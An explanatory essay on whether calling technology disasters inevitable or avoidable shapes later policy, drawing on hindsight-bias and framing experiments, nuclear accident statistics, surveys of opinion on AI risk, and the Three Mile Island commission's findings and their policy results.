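# Inevitable or avoidable: how accounts of technology disasters affect policy, and what this means for AI incidents

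## What does it mean to call a disaster inevitable or contingent?

After a disaster in nuclear power, aviation, construction or another technology, officials, companies, journalists and investigators give accounts of why it happened. Some accounts present the disaster as inevitable, meaning it was bound to happen. Others present it as contingent, meaning it could have gone otherwise if, for example, a valve had closed or a manager had acted on a warning. People who explain AI incidents face the same choice. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, or acts outside its authority.

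Calling a disaster inevitable or avoidable could affect later laws and rules in either direction. People commonly expect "inevitable" to lead to resignation and "avoidable" to lead to rules, since there seems little point in legislating against something that can't be prevented. The opposite expectation is just as reasonable. If one careless crew could have avoided the disaster, the crew is at fault, and the industry can replace them and carry on. If the disaster was bound to happen somewhere, the whole technology is at fault, which is a reason to regulate all of it.

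These expectations contradict each other only if "inevitable" means the same thing in both, and usually it doesn't. The word has at least four meanings: caused by fate or nature, nearly certain given enough exposure, built into the design, and bound to happen unless certain conditions change. A "contingent" disaster is one that could have turned out otherwise, whether it resulted from luck or from an avoidable choice.

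### Fate or nature

In English-speaking legal systems, an act of God is a natural event outside human control, such as an earthquake, that frees a person from liability for what follows. Politicians use the phrase more loosely. After deadly floods in Texas in July 2025, the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, called the flooding "an act of God". In an interview for Inside Climate News' *Why Calling the Texas Flooding ‘An Act of God’* (2025), the sociologist Eric Klinenberg responded by pointing to decisions to develop a vulnerable riverfront, to expand there despite scientists' warnings, and to leave emergency warning systems unfunded. No official controlled the rain, but the number of deaths depended on where people slept and who warned them.

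Klinenberg studied the Chicago heat wave of 1995, which killed more than 700 people. A city health official said at the time that government could not guarantee there would be no heat wave. Officials later called it a "unique meteorological event". The first claim treats heat waves as inevitable and the second treats this one as a fluke, but both left the city government out of the explanation for the deaths.

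The historian Ted Steinberg, in *Acts of God*, surveyed more than a century of American losses from weather and earthquakes and concluded that much of the death and destruction was within human control. Case Western Reserve University's announcement of the book, *Steinberg releases book on 'unnatural' disasters* (2001), opens with a newspaper headline about a tornado, "Twist of Fate", which suggests both luck and destiny. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, according to *An "Act of God"* (2011), people who spoke of an act of God often absolved individuals and institutions of responsibility and economic liability.

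Klinenberg thinks such talk makes the public complacent, which fits the common expectation that it leads to resignation. A survey found something slightly different. In *Does nature or society create risk?*, Von Meding and Chmutina surveyed 507 people from 40 countries about the causes of disasters and the remedies they preferred. Those who attributed the risk to nature still wanted remedies, but they leaned towards purely technical protection and showed less interest in how society had exposed people to hazards. This finding is a correlation, and the same beliefs also correlated with political orientation, so politics may explain both the beliefs and the preferred remedies.

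### Exposure

An event can be very unlikely at any one place and still be close to certain somewhere. Suppose that 400 plants each run a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident every year. Over 25 years they accumulate 400 × 25 = 10,000 plant-years. A plant gets through any one year safely with probability 0.9999, so if the years are independent, all 10,000 pass without an accident with probability 0.9999^10,000, or about 0.37. The chance of at least one accident is what remains:

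1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 0.63

An accident somewhere is more likely than not over 25 years, but a person who lives beside one of the plants faces a chance of about 1 in 400 over the same period. Both figures are correct, so a company spokesman and a campaigner can each honestly quote a different one. The chance of an accident somewhere also approaches certainty more slowly than people tend to assume, reaching 86% after 50 years and 95% after about 75.

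The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), directed by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made this calculation with real estimates. It put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. For the 100 American reactors that the study team expected by about 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt each year. The team wrote that multiplying the figure by 1,000 reactors to get the risk in the year 2000 was "not a valid calculation", because later reactors would be safer, as later cars and aircraft had been.

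They had a point. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical analysis of 174 nuclear accidents, found that accidents costing more than 20 million dollars became rarer per reactor from the 1970s onwards, with a sharp drop after Chernobyl in 1986. Exposure makes a disaster inevitable only if the rate stops falling or falls too slowly. If the yearly chance in the worked example started at 1 in 10,000 and halved every ten years, the chance of at least one accident over all future time would be about 45%.

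The rate can also be wrong from the start. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) compared calculated accident rates with the record. At a calculated 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, the world's 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years should have produced about one case of core damage. There had been three to five, depending on whether the three reactors that melted at Fukushima in Japan in 2011 count as one event or three. That gap is weak evidence, since three or more events would occur by chance between 8% and 19% of the time even if the rate were right. Large releases of radioactivity are harder to attribute to chance. The calculations implied about 0.1 releases and there had been at least two, which would happen by chance about one time in a hundred at most. The comparison is inexact, though, because the calculated rates were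 for light-water reactors and Chernobyl's was a Soviet graphite design.

The nuclear industry's own count, in the World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, is three significant accidents in more than 20,000 reactor-years, or roughly one per 6,700. Using this observed rate in the example raises the chance of an accident within 25 years from 63% to 78%.

Exposure alone is not a reason to single out a technology for blame. People use ladders so often that someone is certain to die in a fall from one this year, yet few people conclude that we should get rid of ladders. A critic who blames a technology has to say something about why its accident rate is what it is.

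### Design and conditions

Some critics hold that certain disasters are inevitable by design, because the structure of the technology produces them and better management cannot rule them out. The best-known version is the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of the "normal accident", which arises from interacting failures in a complex system whose parts affect each other quickly. In the worked example, the claim is that the yearly chance of disaster has a minimum above zero, which no amount of training or inspection can lower.

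Sornette and colleagues found what might look like such a floor in a database of 99 nuclear incidents and accidents. The chance of a loss of at least S fell in proportion to 1/S^0.7, so events costing ten times as much were only about five times rarer. Standard safety calculations had underestimated the frequency of events costing more than a billion dollars by a factor of about a hundred. The researchers explained the pattern by cascades, in which a fault breaks one safety barrier and goes on to the next with probability β, so that it stops after n steps with probability β^n(1 − β), and the damage multiplies along the way. Incidents became about 70% rarer after Chernobyl, but the mix of large and small ones stayed the same. The researchers took the single curve as a sign that the problem has "intrinsic structural roots".

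That evidence is open to doubt. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* uses a much larger dataset, in which the distribution of losses did change shortly after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania. If the distribution can change, it depends at least partly on how people run reactors. Even a stable distribution would show only that nobody had yet found a way to change it.

A weaker and more common claim than Perrow's is that a disaster was conditionally inevitable, meaning that it was bound to happen sooner or later unless people changed certain named conditions. Klinenberg used "inevitable" this way when he told Inside Climate News that by calling the Texas flood an act of God, officials "make the next one inevitable". A disaster that is inevitable in this sense is also avoidable. Because the claim is a warning that includes the remedy, there seems to be little reason for people who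 believe it to become resigned.

### This accident and accidents of its kind

To call an accident contingent is to claim that it would not have happened if some earlier fact had been different. That fact might be a gust of wind, in which case the accident was a matter of luck, or a choice that someone could reasonably have made differently, in which case it was avoidable. Whether a different choice was reasonable depends on what the person knew at the time, which is hard to judge fairly because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable once it is known.

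People who argue about whether a disaster was inevitable are often talking about two different things, this accident on this day and an accident of this kind at some time. The particular accident can be pure chance even when an accident of its kind is close to certain. Suppose that 1,000 different sequences of failure could each wreck a plant, and that each has a 1 in 10 million chance of happening per year. Together they give a chance of 1 in 10,000 per year, the figure in the worked example. Whichever sequence occurs will look like an unlikely coincidence, and investigators will be right to say that nobody could have predicted it, but the 63% figure still holds. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's study used this method, adding up the chances of many separate paths to a core melt.

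The description "freak accident" usually fits the event itself, but it doesn't show how likely other disasters of the same kind are. People who use it mean that the event was a matter of luck, and they imply that nothing like it will happen again. That doesn't follow, because a high overall accident rate can be made up of many different accidents, each unlikely on its own.

People who call a disaster "an accident waiting to happen" mean that it was conditionally inevitable. They imply that it was bound to happen given a standing condition, such as a worn cable or a short-staffed control room, and usually that someone should have dealt with that condition. Almost any accident looks this way afterwards, so the test is whether anyone identified the condition beforehand. Without a dated warning, the phrase may reflect little more than hindsight.

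A human error can be avoidable for the person who made it and close to certain for an industry that employs thousands of workers. An operator could have pressed the other button, but people make mistakes at a fairly steady rate. Rasmussen's team included the likelihood of operator and maintenance errors in their calculations, alongside the failure rates of pumps and valves. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) agreed that different actions by the operators would have kept the accident minor, but still judged that, given the deficiencies it had found, a similar accident was "eventually inevitable".

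### The fight over which story to tell

These distinctions matter in practice because people with something to lose prefer some senses to others. In *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989), the political scientist Deborah Stone sorted people's explanations for public problems into four kinds. Adams (2012), in *Individual Interpretation Matters*, classifies them by whether a purpose guided the action and whether anyone intended the consequence. The examples of intentional and inadvertent causes below come from *Developing Causal Stories*, a public administration textbook from Maricopa Community Colleges.

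| Kind of story | Action | Consequence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental | Unguided | Unintended | A hurricane |
| Mechanical | Unguided | Intended | A machine that performs as designed but causes harm |
| Intentional | Purposeful | Intended | Cigarette makers who went on selling after seeing evidence of harm |
| Inadvertent | Purposeful | Unintended | A school-testing law that led to cuts in programmes for gifted pupils |

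Stone argues that political actors fight to move a problem from one kind to another. Adams quotes her as saying that causal politics is centrally about moving interpretations "from the realm of accident" into the other three kinds, where somebody had control. Those accused try to move the problem back towards accident. Stone considered accident and intention the strongest positions, because one denies all responsibility and the other assigns all of it, and the mechanical and inadvertent stories weaker. In the Texas exchange, Leavitt treated the flood as an accident, while Klinenberg put more weight on decisions that people had made knowing the danger. A smaller example is the false missile alert that the state of Hawaii sent out in 2018. Human error caused the alert, but officials blamed the delay in correcting it on a flaw in the alert system, which shifted the explanation from inadvertent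 to mechanical.

"Act of God" and "freak accident" are opposites on the scale from inevitable to contingent, but Stone's classification treats both as accidental stories because neither leaves anyone in control. It also groups conditional inevitability with avoidable choice, as stories in which somebody could have acted. If Stone is right about what people fight over, whether an account calls a disaster inevitable may matter less than whether it leaves anybody able to do something about it. That would explain why there are examples to support both expectations about policy.

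Stone went further in a later book, writing that causal theories in politics "are neither right nor wrong" (quoted in Warnement 2015, *Defining, Explaining and Testing the Role of Focusing Events in Policy Change*). This seems too strong for technological disasters. An account that is wrong about whether a valve stuck open, for example, is false. But engineers usually find several true causes, and the physical evidence doesn't determine which one an account should emphasize. The choice of what to stress and what to leave out is the account's frame, and it steers readers towards one remedy or another.

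### Inquiries

The most careful accounts of disasters arguably come from inquiries, which are formal investigations that publish findings on causes and usually make recommendations. A president, a minister, a legislature or a regulator may appoint one, and some countries have permanent bodies, such as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States. Several inquiries may run at once. Two weeks after the accident at Three Mile Island, President Jimmy Carter set up a commission of 12 people, including a state governor, a union president, a nuclear engineer and a local resident, while Congress, the industry and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ran their own investigations. Whoever appoints an inquiry also sets its questions. Carter asked his commission to examine the causes, the company, the regulator, the emergency response and the information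 given to the public, but not whether the country should have nuclear power.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island was unusually clear about the limits of its work. It wrote that its findings did not by themselves require the country either to abandon nuclear power or to press ahead with it, and that this decision belonged to the political process. It also did not claim that its recommendations would be enough to make reactors safe.

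Learning whether accounts affect policy requires separating findings, recommendations and the policy response, meaning what governments did after the disaster through laws, rules, new bodies, bans or enforcement. The same people write the findings and the recommendations, so if an inquiry calls a disaster avoidable and then proposes rules for avoiding it, this shows only that its members were consistent. A government may adopt a few of the proposals, or none. It may also act before the inquiry reports, in which case the published account cannot be the cause.

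## How do accounts of a disaster change what people judge and want done?

Experiments avoid the problem of timing, because the researcher decides who reads which account and keeps everything else the same. But these experiments leave out the rest of politics, so they can show only what readers come to believe and what they say they want. Readers are also prone to hindsight bias whichever account they read, because they already know how the disaster ended.

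### Why disasters look inevitable afterwards

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff first measured this effect in the 1970s. His *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of the 1975 paper, describes three experiments on students in Israel. In the first, 367 students read short passages about unfamiliar events, such as the British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some students got only the passage, while others also got a sentence that gave one of the outcomes as the true one, whether or not it was.

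Fischhoff ran this test six times on four events. In all 24 comparisons, students who had read that an outcome happened thought it had been more likely than students who hadn't, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In one comparison, students who had read that the British won put the probability of a British victory at 57%, compared with 34% among students who hadn't. Outcomes that had seemed unlikely gained the most in relative terms, and disasters are usually unlikely beforehand. Fischhoff called the tendency "creeping determinism", though only 2.1% of the students who knew the outcome gave it a probability of 100%.

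The outcome students believed in also affected which facts they thought mattered. One line of the Gurkha passage said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed that the British had won rated its relevance 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed that the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. Warnings also seem more relevant once people know the outcome. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter on the attack on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." A dated warning is therefore good evidence that a disaster was waiting to happen only if one also knows how many other warnings people received that year about things that never went wrong.

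Asking people to ignore the outcome did little to reduce its effect. In the second experiment, 80 students tried to answer as if they did not know what had happened, and the effect fell only from 10.8 points to 9.2. In the third, 94 students guessed the answers of students elsewhere who had not been told the outcome, and the effect was 8.7 points.

Later work suggests that the effect is real but uneven. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work. One in 2021, with 890 participants, succeeded and found an average difference of 0.60 standard deviations. The entry lists two smaller projects, in 2024 and 2025, as failures. An early meta-analysis of many hindsight studies found a small average effect, a correlation of 0.17, and estimated that at most 7% to 27% of people would make a different decision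 because of it.

Part of the shift is also perfectly reasonable. Suppose that someone is 90% sure that a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident each year, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the true figure is 1 in 1,000. If the plant then has an accident within the year, Bayes' rule raises the 10% to

(0.1 × 0.001) / (0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.53

The accident is evidence that the plant was more dangerous than people thought. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, criticizes courts for having no consistent way of treating outcomes as such evidence. The bias arises when people then come to think that they held the 53% view all along, or that the plant's manager should have.

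*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), a review of the field, divides the bias into three parts: misremembering one's own forecast ("I said it would happen"), believing that the event was inevitable ("It had to happen") and believing that one could have foreseen it ("I knew it would happen"). People come to see an event as inevitable mainly because they have a simple causal story for it, and a better story has a stronger effect. A clear and well-constructed account of a disaster will therefore tend to make it look inevitable, even if the writer thinks it was a fluke.

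Whether people believe an outcome was foreseeable depends more on self-interest. People who had some control over a bad outcome tend to say they could not have seen it coming, which protects them from blame, while bystanders tend to say they knew it all along. Roese and Vohs give the example of Benjamin Netanyahu's defeat in the 1999 Israeli election, after which his disappointed supporters showed more hindsight bias than his opponents. After an industrial disaster, one would expect the company to say it was surprised and its critics to say there were warnings, and both may be sincere.

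### The same precaution before and after a flood

Hindsight matters for policy mainly because it can change whether people think someone should have taken a precaution. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) put that question to 76 Stanford undergraduates, who listened to a 30-minute recording with slides. In the scenario, the city of Duluth had built a drawbridge that nobody needed to raise in winter. If ice or a loose boat jammed under it, the river could flood and cause about $1 million of damage. The city could prevent this by paying an operator $100,000 a year to watch the river.

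In 1947, the judge Learned Hand set out what became the standard test for such cases in American negligence law. A party is careless if the burden of a precaution is smaller than the probability of the harm multiplied by the loss. Here the precaution costs $100,000 and the loss would be $1 million, so the city should hire the operator if the chance of a flood in any year is above 10%. The students only had to estimate that chance. They all heard the same witnesses, including a meteorologist who said that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years but had never risen as high as the new bridge.

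One group heard the evidence at a planning meeting before any flood. A second heard it at a trial, after the city had decided against hiring the operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. A third heard the same trial, but the judge also warned the jurors about hindsight and asked them to think of all the ways events might have gone differently.

| Group | Students | Thought the city should hire, or should have hired, the operator |
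|---|---|---|
| Before the flood | 25 | 24% |
| After the flood | 26 | 58% |
| After the flood, with a warning about hindsight | 25 | 56% |

About three quarters of the students who judged in advance rejected the precaution, but a majority of those who judged afterwards called the decision to go without it negligent. The judge's warning made no detectable difference.

In this experiment, judging that the flood had been likely went together with judging that the city could and should have prevented it, rather than with resignation. The case made it easy to see the flood as preventable, because the students were told of a precaution that would have worked and what it would have cost. In the terms used above, they judged the flood conditionally inevitable, given that there was no operator. The experiment also suggests that people will demand more precautions after a disaster whatever the official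 account says, so any effect of the account would be in addition to that increase.

The study was small, and its participants were students who judged alone and without instructions on the burden of proof. People may also be more inclined to blame in a trial than in a planning meeting. Many students gave estimates of 5% or 15%, on either side of the 10% threshold, so some may have decided the case first and picked a number to match. Kamin and Rachlinski also raise the possibility that the people judging beforehand were the ones who were wrong, because people underestimate dangers that have not yet happened. If so, a disaster partly corrects public opinion, and the stricter rules people want afterwards may be closer to the right ones.

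### Imagining that it went otherwise

An account that presents a disaster as contingent invites readers to imagine it not happening, which psychologists call counterfactual thinking. In *Norm Theory*, Kahneman and Miller (1986) proposed that people judge an event against the alternatives it brings to mind, and that abnormal events bring alternatives to mind more easily than normal ones. When people imagine an event not happening, they usually remove something unusual and seldom add something unlikely. If a man dies in a crash on a road he had never taken before, his family will imagine him taking his usual road.

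How easily people can imagine a better outcome affects how they feel about what happened and what they want done about it. In early tests of the theory, students recommended more compensation for victims when things could easily have turned out well. *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret* (2018) repeated three classic experiments in two preregistered studies with 684 participants, and confirmed that people associate more regret with a bad outcome when it follows from an exception to someone's routine.

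Because of this tendency, readers can more easily imagine away a strange decision by the night shift than ten years of short staffing, which has come to seem normal. Left to work out for themselves how a disaster could have been avoided, they will probably settle on the last odd thing that happened, and can then easily conclude that the remedy is to stop it from happening again.

Imagining that a disaster had not happened sometimes makes it seem more inevitable, as Roese and Olson (1996) found in *Counterfactuals, causal attributions and the hindsight bias*. Roese and Vohs argue that the effect depends on what people imagine. If they picture only a different result ("she might have won"), the actual result looks less certain. If they picture a specific cause that would have changed the result ("she would have won if she had trained harder"), they have also found an explanation for the defeat,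 which makes the defeat seem inevitable given that she didn't train harder. Petrocelli et al. (2012) also cite evidence that counterfactuals can strengthen hindsight bias, and note that these thoughts tend to make a cause stand out in people's minds.

When investigators write that a tank would have held if the company had replaced a valve, readers may conclude both that the accident was avoidable and that it was inevitable with the old valve in place.

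People can probably learn to see a past event as less inevitable. Roese and Vohs identify one method, "consider the opposite", as consistently effective. In a study of diagnosis, physicians who had to give a reason why each of several competing diagnoses might have been true showed less hindsight bias than physicians who got no such instruction. Kamin and Rachlinski's jurors only had to think about alternatives, not give reasons for them, which may be why the judge's warning failed. The method works best with two or three alternatives. People who try to produce ten find it hard, and they take the difficulty as a sign that the event was inevitable.

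### One event or a pattern

How an account is framed can also change whom people hold responsible. Shanto Iyengar's *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991) compared television news that presented a social problem through a single case with news that presented it through general trends. Viewers were more likely to hold the individuals involved responsible after seeing a single case, and society or government after seeing trends, although the difference varied by issue.

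News about a disaster mostly covers that one event. Researchers at the universities of Missouri and Oklahoma analysed 927 reports on 11 American natural disasters between 2001 and 2010. According to a summary by The Journalist's Resource, the reports dealt mainly with who was hurt, what was destroyed and what was happening at the time.

A team led by Tara Goddard, an urban planner at Texas A&M University, tested how news coverage of road deaths affects whom readers blame. The team had reviewed 200 news reports of crashes involving pedestrians or cyclists and found that small choices of wording repeatedly shifted blame towards the pedestrian or cyclist. In an experiment published in 2019, participants read different versions of a story about a crash. In one change, quoted in *Does news coverage of crashes affect perceived blame?* (Nira, 2020), "A car jumped the curb" became "A driver drove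 over the curb". Readers of the standard version tended to blame the pedestrian, while readers of the driver-focused version blamed the pedestrian less and the driver more.

Another version added crash statistics and a description of the road. Hannigan (2021) reports in *Research*, for Rutgers University, that its readers shifted blame from the pedestrian to the road and were more likely to support lower speed limits and changes to street design. They learned that crashes like this one happen regularly, which is close to being told that such crashes are inevitable by exposure, yet they wanted more regulation. They also learned that fast traffic and unsafe road design were common factors, which more or less identifies what to fix, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the statistics from the effect of the implied remedy. Both university summaries give the direction of the changes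 but not their size.

### Who or what caused the harm

In four experiments published in 2014, the psychologists Michael Siegrist and Bernadette Sütterlin found that people rated the same loss, such as a given number of dead birds, as worse when humans had caused it than when nature had. An account that attributes a disaster to human action rather than nature may therefore make it seem more serious as well as more preventable.

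Changing one word has much less effect. *Natural Hazard Versus Natural Disaster*, a 2023 experiment by Vinnell and colleagues, asked 604 people in Wellington, New Zealand, about preparing for either "natural hazards" or "natural disasters". The main result was that the two groups barely differed in their average attitudes and intentions. The relationships between answers did differ. For example, people who intended to prepare were more likely to look for information, but only in the "hazard" group. The researchers' plausible guess is that "disaster" may bring to mind devastation that has already happened, which seems less preventable.

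A study of health inequalities measured perceived inevitability itself. In *Why are socioeconomic health inequalities unacceptable?*, Bridger, Hewett and colleagues (2024) told 1,321 British and American participants about differences in life expectancy and varied the explanation. People found the differences least acceptable when they were explained by income, education, social class or neighbourhood, and most acceptable when they were explained by genetics or lifestyle choices. The explanations also changed how inevitable and changeable the differences seemed, and those judgements helped predict how acceptable people found the differences.

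Genetic and lifestyle explanations both made the inequality easier to accept. The genetic explanation makes the early deaths look inevitable, because people can't choose their genes, while the lifestyle explanation makes them look avoidable, because people usually think of lifestyle as a choice. But neither makes the government look very responsible for the deaths. This fits Stone's emphasis on whether somebody had control, though it also matters who had it.

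The experiment closest to the usual arguments after a disaster concerns gambling machines. In *Three Contrasting Accounts of Electronic Gambling Machine Related Harm*, Myles, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) randomly divided 906 adults in New South Wales and Victoria into four groups. The first read a news article that explained gambling harm through the brain's reward system. The second read that manufacturers design the machines to keep people playing, for example by presenting some losses as wins. The third read a press release from an invented industry group that described the harm as rare and a matter of individual responsibility. The fourth read nothing.

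The design article raised agreement that machine designers, venue owners and government should be held responsible, each by 0.27 standard deviations over the group that read nothing. This means about 61% of its readers agreed more strongly than the median person in that group; with no effect, 50% would. Agreement that designers were responsible rose from 77% to 88%. Agreement that individual gamblers were responsible stayed at around 90% in every group. Myles and colleagues had expected blame to move from gamblers to companies, but people seem able to blame more than one party at once.

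Support for policy moved less. The researchers asked about 13 measures, and the design article clearly raised support for only four: a complete ban on the machines, compulsory schemes in which players set limits in advance, treatment paid for by gambling taxes, and mass media campaigns. The largest of these effects that the researchers highlight was also 0.27 standard deviations, for the ban. The industry press release clearly lowered support for one measure, a ban in pubs and clubs, by the same amount. The article about the brain, which comes nearest to saying that some people are bound to be harmed, did not reduce support for regulation. The widest gaps, 0.43 and 0.44 standard deviations for the two bans, were between readers of the design article and readers of the press release. That comparison may be the most realistic, since companies and critics usually publish at the same time, although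 in real life readers see both and in the experiment each reader saw only one.

### Accounts of AI

Most framing experiments on AI compare hopeful messages with worrying ones. In one of the larger experiments, run in May 2024 and published in 2025, about 3,000 Americans read a roughly 400-word mock news article on the risks of AI, a matching article on its benefits, or only a definition. On seven-point scales, the article about risks lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points and raised support for federal regulation by 0.21. The article about benefits raised support for development by 0.24 and left support for regulation unchanged. Each article covered jobs, health care, education and public safety, so the effects can't be traced to any one argument. The length of the message may also matter. In an earlier experiment with one-sentence messages, 58% of people supported developing AI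 without a message, 59% after a positive one and 55% after a negative one.

The subject of a message matters too. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. In every demographic group, risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilize people, and the risk of human extinction had the least. The paper attributes this partly to people's reluctance to think about death. Another possible reason is that readers can't see what they could do about extinction, but comparing topics can't show whether this is true.

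Two other projects studied related questions, but neither tested accounts of a disaster. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three surveys, with 7,867 American adults in total, that measured support for policies against harm from AI after people read short messages. The messages were about what AI is and the bias in it, not about accidents. *The As-If Machine* (2026) used AI to write personalized "what if" stories about two policy risks, cuts to science funding and cyberattacks on satellites, and compared them with stories by experts and with an unrelated activity. The personalized stories made distant risks feel closer, but they described possible futures, whereas an account of a disaster describes a past that the reader already knows.

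### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have varied only whether an account calls a disaster inevitable and then measured support for regulation. The experiments above vary the cause, the wording, the breadth of the story or its tone, and inevitability either changes along with them or is not emphasized. Bridger and colleagues measured inevitability but did not vary it directly.

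The missing experiment would have to separate whether the disaster was bound to happen from whether anyone could have done something about it, since accounts usually combine the two. Participants could all read the same report of a chemical tank leak, with the same number of injuries, followed by one of four closing sentences.

| | Nobody in a position to prevent it | Somebody in a position to prevent it |
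|---|---|---|
| Bound to happen | "No inspection can find this kind of crack, so a tank was certain to fail somewhere." | "With inspections this rare, a tank was certain to fail sooner or later." |
| Could have gone otherwise | "The tank failed because of a lightning strike that could as easily have missed." | "The tank would have held if the manager had approved the repair." |

A fifth group would read the report without a closing sentence. If talk of inevitability makes people resigned, as is commonly expected, support for new rules should be lower in the top row than in the bottom row. If Stone is right, the rows should matter little and support should be higher in the right-hand column. The survey would need to ask about several remedies separately. Someone who believes that no inspection can find the crack has good reason to want fewer tanks but no reason to want more inspections, and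 a single question about "more regulation" would hide that difference. The researchers should also ask how inevitable the leak seemed, because a causal explanation can make an event look inevitable even when the writer says it could have gone differently.

The study would need to be fairly large, at about 1,700 people, but this is well within the range of existing surveys on AI. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.27 standard deviations, the size of the larger effects in the gambling study, researchers would need about 215 people in each of two groups. To have the same chance of detecting that the effect of "bound to happen" differs by that much between the two columns, they would need about 430 people in each of the four cells.

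### Opinion and law

Even a strong result would only show a change in survey answers, and public support often exists for years without becoming law. In the gambling study, more than 80% of the comparison group supported schemes in which players commit to limits, before reading anything. The researchers ran the survey in 2020, using a list of measures based on recommendations that Australia's Productivity Commission made in 2010, and concluded that the law may not match what the community expects. When four in five people already support a measure, a better account of the harm can add little support, and something else must be keeping the measure from becoming law.

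Public opinion on AI looks similar. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which people chose between policy packages whose features varied at random. People strongly supported regulating AI, and generally preferred safety to innovation and public oversight to self-regulation by companies. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reports an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 US adults, in which two thirds said the government had done too little to rein in AI. The share was almost the same among Democrats, independents and Republicans.

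Agreeing with a survey statement takes little effort, and it doesn't show that people will vote or campaign on the issue. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, argue that AI has little political salience and that politicizing it reduces its potential to mobilize people. Experiments also show every participant the account, which doesn't happen in politics. FrameWorks Institute, for example, kept each message on the screen for at least 30 seconds. News coverage of a disaster fades quickly. In the study of American disaster news, nearly two thirds of the coverage came in the first 30 days, and apart from Hurricane Katrina the national outlets followed a disaster for an average of 178 days. An inquiry that takes a year will publish its account after most of those outlets have stopped covering the disaster.

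## What happened when inquiries said an accident was bound to happen?

The commission that investigated Three Mile Island worked faster than most inquiries, reporting on 30 October 1979, seven months after the accident. The next day its chairman, the mathematician John Kemeny, appeared before a joint hearing of the two congressional subcommittees that oversaw nuclear safety. Congress was still deciding what to do about nuclear power, so the commission's account had about as good a chance of affecting policy as any inquiry's does.

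### The accident at Three Mile Island

The damaged reactor, Unit 2, had two loops of water. Water in the reactor loop, under too much pressure to boil, carried heat out of the core. That heat turned water in the steam loop to steam, which drove the turbine. At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979 the pumps in the steam loop stopped, probably because a leak of about a cup of water had set off a false signal.

*Book Review* (Piccard, 2011), a long summary of Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents*, describes what went wrong in the first 13 seconds. Backup pumps started, but workers had left the valves in front of them closed after maintenance two days earlier. A repair tag hid one of the two lights that would have shown this. As heat built up, a relief valve on the reactor loop opened to let off pressure and stuck open. A control room light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but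 the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours, and an emergency system started pumping in more. The operators had no instrument that measured the water level in the core. They could see the level in the pressurizer, a tank that protects the pipes from surges in pressure, and it was rising even though the core was losing water. They had been trained not to let that tank fill up, so they cut back the emergency flow. That left too little water to cool the core, and about half of the core melted.

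Nearly all the radioactive material stayed inside the plant's buildings. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island gave an example estimate of 0.7 extra cancer deaths among the two million people within 50 miles, which means about a 50% chance of no extra deaths. It considered short-lived mental stress the most serious health effect.

### A conditional finding

Other investigators had already blamed operator error for the accident at Three Mile Island. The Kemeny Commission agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but thought this explained very little. The operators' training had not prepared them for serious accidents, and the written procedures could be read as telling them to do what they did. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, with no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Operators at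 another plant had made the same mistake earlier, without serious damage. Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor, had asked for clear new instructions "in the strongest terms", but none followed.

The commission judged that these deficiencies made such an accident "eventually inevitable". That judgement held only while the deficiencies remained, and people could correct all of them. The commission's recommendations closely followed its list of deficiencies, and the government and industry adopted versions of most of the recommendations.

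| Condition | What the commission recommended | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Poor operator training | Accredited training institutions and regular practice on simulators | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission required better training and an engineer on call for every shift; the industry opened a training academy in 1985 |
| Confusing control rooms | Instruments that show the actual position of valves | The regulator required them, along with a warning when cooling water is close to boiling |
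| Lost warnings | Systematic review of experience at all plants | The regulator set up an office to do this, and the industry began sharing reports |
| Weak management | Higher standards for companies, partly set by the industry itself | The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, began inspecting and grading plants |
| Poor emergency plans | Federal approval of state plans before a plant opens | From 1980 the regulator required plans covering about ten miles around each plant |
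| A badly run regulator | A single administrator instead of five commissioners | President Carter kept the five and gave the chairman more power |

The commission thought the existing rules were so complicated that companies had come to mistake compliance for safety, so it did not simply want more regulation. It also put much weight on emergency plans, because it did not expect its advice to rule out another serious accident.

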